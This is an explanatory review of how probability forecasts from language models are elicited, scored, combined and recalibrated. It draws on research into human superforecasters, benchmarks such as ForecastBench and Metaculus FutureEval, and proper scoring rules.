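# Eliciting, combining and recalibrating probability forecasts from language models: what research on human forecasters offers

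## Probability forecasts, how they are judged, and how well people and models make them

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting a probability on a future event by weighing news, history and argument, where no ready-made statistical model covers the case. Intelligence analysts, traders and hobbyists on forecasting websites all do it, and in recent years researchers have had large language models do it too. A typical question in the spring of 2025 was whether the company xAI would release its language model Grok 4 before the end of the year. Someone who followed the company might have said 85%, and a language model given a few news articles might have said 70%. After Elon Musk announced on June 27 that the release would come just after July 4, the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, jumped to between 95% and 99% (Alur,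 Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). The market resolved to yes on July 22.

That outcome does not show whether 85% was the better forecast, because the release would still have been likely if the real chance was 70%. We can tell which forecaster is better only by choosing a score and applying it over a series of questions.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the questions:

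Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The example below applies it to three real questions with invented forecasts.

| Question | Outcome | Person | Squared error | Model | Squared error |
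|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 released before the end of 2025 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.70 | 0.0900 |
| Alphabet's share price reaches $190 by December 2024 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.3600 | 0.55 | 0.2025 |
| Billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.128 | | 0.098 |

The model wins, although the person did better on two questions of the three. One share price decided it. This is why serious comparisons use hundreds of questions, and even then the gaps between good forecasters are a hundredth of a point or so. The third row also shows how little an easy question adds to anyone's score. A set full of easy questions gives everybody a low average, so a Brier score of 0.11 on one set of questions means nothing beside a 0.11 on another. (Brier's original version sums the error over both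 outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. Some of the research on human forecasters uses it, and its numbers are then twice as large.)

A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 70% chance, about 35 of them should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions, of which 30 will resolve yes.

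| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% on all 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 60% on 40 questions, 10% on the other 60 | 24 of the 40, 6 of the 60 | 0.150 |
| Cleo | 50% on the same 40, 25% on the same 60 | 24 of the 40, 6 of the 60 | 0.1675 |

Ana has perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. Ben has both. Cleo sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but states her probabilities too timidly. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into parts that match this intuition:

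Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty of the base rate

The last part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone here. Ben's sorting lowers his score by 0.06, to 0.150. Cleo's sorting lowers hers by the same amount, but her timidity adds 0.0175. Anyone with a record of Cleo's past forecasts and their outcomes could remove that 0.0175 by reading 60% wherever she writes 50% and 10% wherever she writes 25%. No such correction can improve Ana's score, because she gives every question 30% and a formula would change every forecast to the same number.

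Corrections of this kind usually work on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2, 99% is about 4.6 and 99.9% is about 6.9, while 10%, 1% and 0.1% are the corresponding negative values. Moving from 50% to 60% covers 0.4 units and moving from 90% to 99% covers 2.4, though both are steps of about ten percentage points. This fits the way evidence accumulates, since it takes much more evidence to establish odds of 99 to 1 than odds of 9 to 1. The Brier score barely distinguishes between such extreme forecasts when they are right. If the event happens, saying 99.9% instead of 99% improves a forecaster's score by only about 0.0001.

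### What the intelligence tournaments found

Much of what is known about improving people's forecasts comes from one tournament. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups forecast geopolitical events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of these groups, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

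*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years. Training taught people to start from reference classes (how often events of this kind happen), to average multiple estimates, and to watch for common biases. Teams shared information and debated their reasons. After the first year, the project also named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. Each of these steps improved both calibration and discrimination.

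*Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) gives the sizes of these effects. A tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole tournament year. In the first year, teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. New superforecasters became about 50% more accurate once they joined an elite team. The project's statisticians combined the forecasts by giving more weight to people with better records, then pushed the average away from 50%, which is called extremizing. These combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

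Some of those numbers isolate a single cause better than others. The estimates for training and teaming come from random assignment. The 50% combines whatever talent the superforecasters had with the effects of working with one another and the extra effort that the title seems to have inspired. The 60% and 78% reflect everything the project did, so they don't show how much the combining formula added by itself. Still, luck does not explain the superforecasters' results. Forecasters who had only been lucky would have fallen back to the average the following year, but about 70% of the superforecasters stayed in the top 2%.

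### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, went back to the tournament data to model why such different measures all helped. Their model assumes a hidden quantity that sums up everything bearing on an event, and the event happens if this quantity ends up above a threshold. Each forecaster has only a personal reading of it. Bias is how far the readings sit too high or too low on average across questions. Information is the part of their variation that moves with the hidden quantity. Noise is the remaining variation, which comes from things unconnected with what will happen, such as mood, a vivid headline, or where the reading happened to start. Given enough forecasts and outcomes, the three can be estimated separately, because bias shifts the mean, information makes forecasts covary with outcomes, and noise adds excess variance.

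Noise worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score even when the average answer is right. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, and a forecaster answers 50% half the time and 90% the other half. Compared with always answering 70%, the expected score is worse by 0.04, the variance of the answers, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who always answers 80%, a bias of ten points, scores only 0.01 worse on average. Taking the mean of many answers removes the loss from noise but not the loss from bias.

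Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction contributed to the gains from training, teaming and selection. This was surprising for training, which the project's psychologists had designed to counter cognitive biases but which worked largely by making people's answers less erratic. The superforecasters' advantage also seems to have come more from controlling random error than from interpreting the news unusually well. The decomposition depends on the model's assumptions about how readings are distributed, so it is an interpretation of the tournament data and is less direct evidence than the randomized comparisons it is meant to explain.

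Noise in a person's forecasts is hard to observe because people remember their earlier answers. A language model can answer the same question ten times with no memory of its previous attempts, and the ten probabilities will differ. Alur and colleagues attribute the differences to runs in which the model misses a key piece of information or settles on the wrong base rate, and to the randomness in how language models generate text. Machine forecasting systems are designed largely to deal with this variation.

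### How a machine forecast is made

The simplest systems send the question to a language model and read a probability out of the reply. Most serious systems add a loop, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes in general form. The system starts from the question and the information available at the time, takes an action such as a search, adds the result to what it has, and repeats until it issues a forecast. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, is a well-documented example.

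The system begins by giving the question to several independent agents, each a language model with access to a search engine. Alur and colleagues settled on ten forecasts per question. Each agent writes a query, reads the results, uses them to choose the next query, and continues until it is ready to estimate a probability. On a set of 498 questions, forecasts scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 when the researchers' program used the better of two search services to run a few queries fixed in advance, and 0.1140 when the agents steered the search themselves. Search made a much larger difference on live markets, where a model without it may have to forecast next week's events from training data that stop a year earlier. On 64 markets that closed in late August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, and the latter is worse than answering 50% every time.

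The system then has to merge the ten probabilities. Their plain average scored 0.1140, against 0.1182 for a single run picked at random. Giving all ten to another language model and asking for a final judgment did worse than averaging, apparently because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor with a narrower job did help. It looks for points on which the ten runs disagree, such as a base rate or a matter of fact, and runs new searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised probability if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average. In a separate test, this arrangement scored 0.1125.

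The last step corrects forecasts that are too close to 50%. Like Cleo, the language models in these experiments would often write 60% where the evidence supported something like 85%, and even for settled matters they tended to stop at 95% on the ground that unexpected things happen. Alur and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training that makes models agreeable to human raters. They correct it with Platt scaling, which here multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81%, and 90% becomes 98%. Applying this to the plain average lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They report the same score for the complete system, including the supervisor, so the gains from the separate tests cannot simply be added up.

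On the same 498 questions, the median superforecaster answer scored 0.1110. The system scored slightly better, but Alur and colleagues concluded that the two were statistically indistinguishable. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

In the first of these results, the machine may have had access to the answers. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, before the events, while the machine made its predictions afterwards, under instructions to use only older material. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak: the outcome may be in the model's training data, or a search may return a page that contains it. Search engines are poor at dating pages, and an article published in June may include an update from December. Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results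 and then checked 502 results by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of results revealed information about the outcome. As a worst case, they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every heavily flagged question, and the score of the uncorrected system moved only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This suggests that the leaks the detector caught had little effect on the score, but it missed 9 of the 25 leaks found in the manual check.

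### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

A cleaner test is to ask about things that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) does this with a large pool of questions that a program generates and regularly renews. The Forecasting Research Institute, in which Tetlock is also involved, runs the benchmark. Half of the weight goes to dataset questions, which are written from templates over public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half goes to market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, when enough of its questions have resolved.

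The institute collected the human forecasts in mid-2024 by surveying members of the public and superforecasters. About eight superforecasters answered each question on average, and the benchmark uses their median. This standard is demanding because, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) pointed out, it compares a single model with a crowd, and the median of a crowd usually beats most of its members. The objection applies less to the systems now at the top, which themselves average several runs or several models.

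No current system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so the institute compares them by adjusting every Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. On that adjusted scale, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026 that the superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points. The two systems tied for second place used very different methods. xAI averaged eight forecasts from a preview of its Grok 4.20 model, which could search the web. The start-up Cassi ran a long pipeline with sub-questions, filtered search results, several models and a further model to weigh their reasoning. AI systems had improved by 0.015 points over the previous year, and from the trend the researchers expected them to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

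It came somewhat sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's system also ranked above that median on market questions, which no system had done before. Those questions are more often about one-off events, for which a long data series is little help. "Indistinguishable" means that a test for a difference failed to find one. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, about what two equally good forecasters would produce. For the xAI and DeepMind entries it was between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity because a modest human lead could easily give the same result. The institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

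Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes claims that AI systems have reached parity with human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the human forecasters stopped competing two years ago. Every claim of parity compares systems that improve by the month with human forecasts from 2024, and the statistical link between the two sets of questions weakens over time. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges this in its own caveats. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in the spring, adds that the 2024 forecasters answered a great many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, although the benefit of teamwork was among the project's best-supported findings. AI developers, meanwhile, now know exactly which data series the dataset questions draw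 on.

Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its points about the design are fair, and they affect what "superforecaster level" means, which is the level of about eight skilled people working quickly and mostly alone. In April 2026 the company put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059, and called the human lead there commanding. Three months later an AI system was ahead. Good Judgment replies that many market questions can be answered by looking up data (whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, for instance), and that some systems may simply be repeating the market prices they can see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 11, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price it was given, including the superforecaster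 median and Cassi's system.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Until its results are out, the best evidence on the disputed point comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pays for a new human baseline each time. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the bots. They answer before the events, and the bots can't see their forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. This comparison therefore uses shared questions, unlike ForecastBench's leaderboard, and outcomes that were still unknown, unlike the AIA Forecaster's main test. It also allows some of the discussion that Good Judgment says both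 of those lack.

The head-to-head score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. Zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists all six rounds.

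| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals | Significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have never lost a round, but in the latest one, published on December 1, they led by only a quarter of a point (p = 0.935), which is effectively a tie. A round has only about a hundred shared questions, and in the spring the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so a small advantage on either side could go undetected for several more seasons. Four of the ten professionals still finished the summer ahead of every bot, whereas in the spring professionals had taken nine of the top ten places.

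*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, though he regards such open contests as exhibition matches.

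Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Results from ForecastBench and FutureEval are consistent with parity, but AI has so far beaten top humans only in particular contests and on particular question types. Alexander adds that parity is still in doubt for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute is now preparing a new test.

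## What counts as a language model's probability

Every score in these comparisons is calculated from a forecaster's probability. With a person, there is little choice about how to get that probability, since the researcher asks for it and writes down the answer. With a language model, at least three numbers could count as its probability for the same question, and they can be far apart.

### Three ways to read a probability

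A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and draws the next token at random with those probabilities as weights. To get a verbalized probability, the researcher asks how likely an event is, lets the model write its reply, and extracts the number. To get a yes-token probability, the researcher asks whether the event will happen and looks up the probability of "yes" as the next token. Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, used both to forecast how conversations would end, and wrote the yes-token probability as

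P(yes) = exp(z_yes / T) / Σ exp(z_t / T)

Here z is a token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. Lowering it shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible tokens and "yes" had a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1, it would have 84% at 0.5.

The remaining option is to run the model many times and take either the share of runs that answer "yes" or the mean of the probabilities that the runs write. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that, at a temperature of 1, the share of one-word "yes" answers converges on the yes-token probability. The mean of the written probabilities can also be calculated without repeated runs. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes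 a system that weights each probability the model might write by the chance that the model writes it. These equivalences no longer hold when the model reasons before it answers, because each run's reasoning changes the probabilities of the possible answers.

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting, and a model gives these invented figures.

| Reading | How the researcher gets it | Value |
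|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | One run that ends in a written probability | 0.70 |
| Yes-token probability | The chance of "yes" as the first token of a yes-or-no answer | 0.95 |
| Sample mean | The average of 20 written probabilities | 0.62 |

These numbers can differ without any error. The 0.70 is one draw from a spread of numbers the model could have written, centred on 0.62. The 0.95 measures how likely the model is to reply "yes", rather than how likely the cut is. A person who thought a cut 70% likely and had to answer in one word would say "yes" every time, so anyone predicting her reply should be nearly certain of it.

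Keeling and Street criticize all three as measures of what a model believes. A written number is sampled at random, so even a model with a definite degree of belief would report it only by chance. The probability of the token "yes" leaves out other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" and "absolutely". *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes adding up the probabilities of all replies that express assent, but that still leaves replies such as "probably", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the token probabilities. Repeated sampling addresses the randomness of a single answer, but the spread of answers depends on the temperature the user sets. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 distorts least, though they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of answers match a degree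 of belief.

Whether any of the three is the model's own judgment depends on what a degree of belief is, and two philosophical views of that lead to experiments. The mentalist view holds that a degree of belief is a real state inside the forecaster that helps to cause behaviour, so the best measure is the one that tracks that state. On the behaviourist view, it is whatever number makes sense of the forecaster's choices.

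### Stated beliefs and bets

Economists often distrust what people say they believe and look instead at what they will bet. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the usual link between belief and betting. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 should accept a bet that wins 4 euros if the claim is true and loses 6 if it is false, since the expected gain and the expected loss are both 2.4 euros. But bets are also an imperfect measure of belief, because someone who believes the claim to degree 0.6 may refuse this bet out of a dislike of losing money.

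Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran the corresponding check on language models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how probable the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched versions, which pose the same problem to anyone maximizing expected value. For example, one version told the model to act if the probability exceeded 33.3%, another to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third to decide on a bet that won two points or lost one. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number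 per case, the inferred belief, had to account for all the answers.

For the most capable models, the inferred belief predicted answers that the researchers had held back, with a concordance index (the share of pairs ranked in the right order) of 0.8 to 0.95. A single verbalized probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. A capable model's written probability is therefore a good guide to what the model will do, so it passes the behaviourist's test. It can still be inaccurate, because a model can bet consistently on a mistaken belief.

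Smolin and Wilder also had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, and drew several probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. So the 20 samples in the central bank example need to be 20 fresh runs, because drawing the final number 20 times after the same reasoning would miss much of the spread.

### Fifty-fifty and round numbers

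People also use numbers to express things other than probabilities. In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, too many respondents answer exactly 50%. Fischhoff (1999) reports that this excess disappears when the response scale shows explicit options, and concludes that some people write 50 for "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, examined how to redistribute these answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of dying within ten years, and whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know. A scoring rule treats both kinds of answer the same way, so if an event has a real chance of 3%, writing 50% to mean "I don't know" worsens the expected Brier score by 0.22 compared with answering 3%.

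Forecasters' exact numbers carry information that is lost when they are put into words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. Friedman and colleagues also took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides about the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, shows how much Brier scores worsened under different rounding schemes.

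| Forecasters | Three confidence ratings | Seven verbal phrases, unequal intervals | Seven verbal phrases, equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 11.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters | 236.1% | 6.1% | 40.4% |

The superforecasters had far more precision to lose from rounding. The difference between the two seven-phrase schemes suggests that much of this precision was in forecasts near 0% and 100%. Seven equal intervals are each about 14 percentage points wide, so rounding to the middle of the lowest one turns a forecast of 1% into 7%.

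Language models also tend to give round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that most verbalized confidence fell between 80% and 100% and on multiples of five. Rounding to multiples of five does little harm. For a well-calibrated forecaster, rounding by r worsens the expected Brier score by r², which averages about 0.0002 when rounding to the nearest five percentage points. The typical difference between good forecasters is 0.01, fifty times as large. Rounding matters more for very unlikely events, where 5% may stand for anything from one chance in 20 to one in 200. Bunching between 80% and 100% would be much worse, because it leaves little room to separate events that will happen from those that won't.

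### Trivia questions and future events

However, the bunching comes from question answering, where the model gives an answer and then states its confidence that the answer is right. Because it has already picked the answer it rates most likely, even a well-calibrated model that knows the subject should give high numbers. In a yes-or-no forecast, 10% expresses as much confidence as 90%. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reports 1,007 forecasts by twelve models on 31 questions about future events. The forecasts leaned towards yes, with a median of 60% and a mean of about 57%, although only 14 of the 31 questions resolved yes. The models in the AIA Forecaster were underconfident. A model's overconfidence on trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to how its forecasts will err.

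Most comparisons of verbal and token-based confidence share this limitation. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that on unfamiliar factual questions, token-based confidence fell very low while verbalized confidence stayed too high. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared token-based confidence with the confidence of people who had read a model's explanation of its answer. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, token-based confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, and readers' confidence was higher for it about 59% to 60% of the time. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The models' ordinary prose therefore did not convey information that their token probabilities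 contained. The experiment did not test what numbers the models would have written if asked.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests the mentalist view more directly. The researchers gave four models multiple-choice factual questions, first without and then with the option to decline. Confidence measured in the first round strongly predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also shifted the internal activations along the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. The model declined less often when the shift was towards high confidence and more often when it was towards low confidence, so some internal state that works like confidence affects behaviour. Verbalized confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers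 from wrong ones, but it helped to predict declining even after controlling for token-based confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures partially reflect something richer inside the model, which is a reason not to call either one the true belief.

Asking a model about several alternatives can improve the probability it writes. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that models are suggestible about things they know little of. A model might give 60% to the claim that an obscure person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the person was born in 1990. Their method has the model propose rival answers, gets its confidence in each, and divides by the total, which here gives 50% for each year. Combined with repeated sampling, this lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077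 on one set of trivia questions and 0.092 on another, compared with the best existing method. But Jhang reports that when Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 give four candidate answers with probabilities, calibration error fell on two datasets and rose on a third. Jhang had models give five weighted estimates of one probability and found fewer answers at the extremes in all 15 setups, but the test items had no known probabilities, so this doesn't show that the answers were more accurate.

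For events with more than two outcomes, a simpler reason to ask for every probability is that the confidence in one answer doesn't show how the model divided the rest. The forecasting benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026) records only the chosen answer and the confidence in it. If a model gives three election candidates 40%, 35% and 25%, the benchmark records the first candidate at 40%. If the second candidate wins, the scoring rule treats the remaining 60% as the model's probability for the winner, although the model gave that candidate 35%.

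Direct comparisons on real events are few, and the models in them are small or old. Sicilia and colleagues asked models to predict from part of a conversation whether it would end in a deal, a personal attack or some other outcome. GPT-4 and other large models improved on prior knowledge by up to 9% in Brier score. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared verbal and token-based confidence on Metaculus questions and found neither clearly better. Its models had at most 8 billion parameters, its verbal scale ran from 1 to 10 and so could not express a 2% chance, and it judged the models by agreement with human forecasters instead of by outcomes. We can infer little from this about the systems now at the top of the leaderboards.

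Most forecasting systems use the written number, partly for convenience. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) considered reading the token probabilities of "5%", "10%" and so on, or training an extra output layer, but used written probabilities as the simplest method and the most flexible for trying out different strategies.

### The argument that the number is only imitated text

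Some critics think this convenience is a mistake. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a language model stating its confidence is only producing more text. They say it learned to do this from the way people express confidence, which doesn't teach it how often people are right when they express it. They conclude that any calibration must come from outside. They work at or with a company that develops a rival kind of model, but their argument still deserves an answer.

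A language model's stated probability is just words on a screen, but that proves little, because a superforecaster's 70% is too. What matters is whether anything about the event determines which number appears. Experiments by Smolin and Wilder and by Kumaran and colleagues indicate that the written number is part of a wider pattern in what the model does, which would be odd if the number were only a figure of speech.

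Language models learn partly from text in which many people sound sure or unsure, but developers can also train them on outcomes. Sicilia and colleagues, for example, rewarded small models according to how well their written probabilities scored against actual outcomes. The models learned how often things happened from these rewards.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a number produced by imitation carries no information. A model that had learned only how people express probabilities could reproduce their usual mix of 60s, 70s and 90s, but it would have no way of matching the high numbers to the events that go on to happen. Models do match them in ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In the AIA Forecaster's trial on live markets, the forecasts were far worse without search, although the system's habits of expression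 were presumably the same in both conditions and only the information differed. Some of that information may have been other people's forecasts, so the result doesn't prove independent judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers carry no information.

Vandeventer and colleagues make a stronger case about calibration. The probabilities that models write often need correcting, as the AIA Forecaster's did. Whether a model believes the probability it writes is a separate question, and Keeling and Street judged the evidence on it inconclusive in 2024. They quote other researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That is a serious problem for anyone studying honesty in AI, but someone who wants to know whether the central bank will cut rates can still use the model's probabilities, provided that they are also calibrated for new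 events.

### Scoring the candidates

A forecaster can therefore choose among the readings by scoring each on resolved questions. Suppose events like the rate cut in the example happen 65% of the time. The expected Brier score is then 0.2284 for the sample mean of 0.62, 0.2300 for the verbalized 0.70 and 0.3175 for the yes-token probability of 0.95. The sample mean scores only slightly better than the verbalized probability, so a forecaster would need a great many questions to tell them apart.

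Every reading of a model's probability must be scored on the same questions, and the mix of questions can change which forecaster looks better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and looks better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with the base rate within groups of questions, and splits the Brier score into calibration and discrimination.

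The yes-token probability may be far too extreme and still rank events better than the written number does, with its 95% forecasts coming true more often than its 85% forecasts. Its raw score would then be worse, but it could score better after a correction fitted to past outcomes. A fair test therefore scores every reading before and after such a correction, on questions not used to fit it.

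## Proper scoring rules as incentives, instructions and training rewards

Scores can change how people and models forecast, as well as show which forecaster did better. A tournament organizer can pay people according to their scores, a user can describe the scoring rule in a language model's prompt, and a developer can train a model with the score as its reward. All three uses need a score that favours honest reports, but some plausible scores favour dishonest ones.

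### Why an honest report does best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports f. The squared error will be (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to separate the forecaster's error from the unpredictability of the event. The forecaster's report, f, affects only (p − f)², which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. An honest report therefore gives the best expected score, and any other report worsens it by the square of its distance from p. A score is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, whatever the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

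Absolute error fails this test. For someone who believes an event is 70% likely, the expected absolute error is 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Marking answers right or wrong also fails. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts proper scores with the standard reward for training reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Under that reward, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure.

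### Log, spherical and beta scores

The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scores. The log score is ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it does not, so it is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(f² + (1 − f)²), so it lies between 0 and 1. The scores compare as follows when they are turned into penalties and the event happens.

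| Forecast | Brier | Log (−ln f) | Spherical (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

When an event happens, a forecast of 1% instead of 10% raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth and doubles the log penalty. A forecast of 0% receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score.

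The two scores therefore weight kinds of dishonesty or carelessness differently. Under the Brier score, saying 60% when the real chance is 50% raises the expected penalty by 0.01, over 120 times as much as saying 0.1% when the real chance is 1%. Under the log score, the first error raises it only about one and a half times as much as the second.

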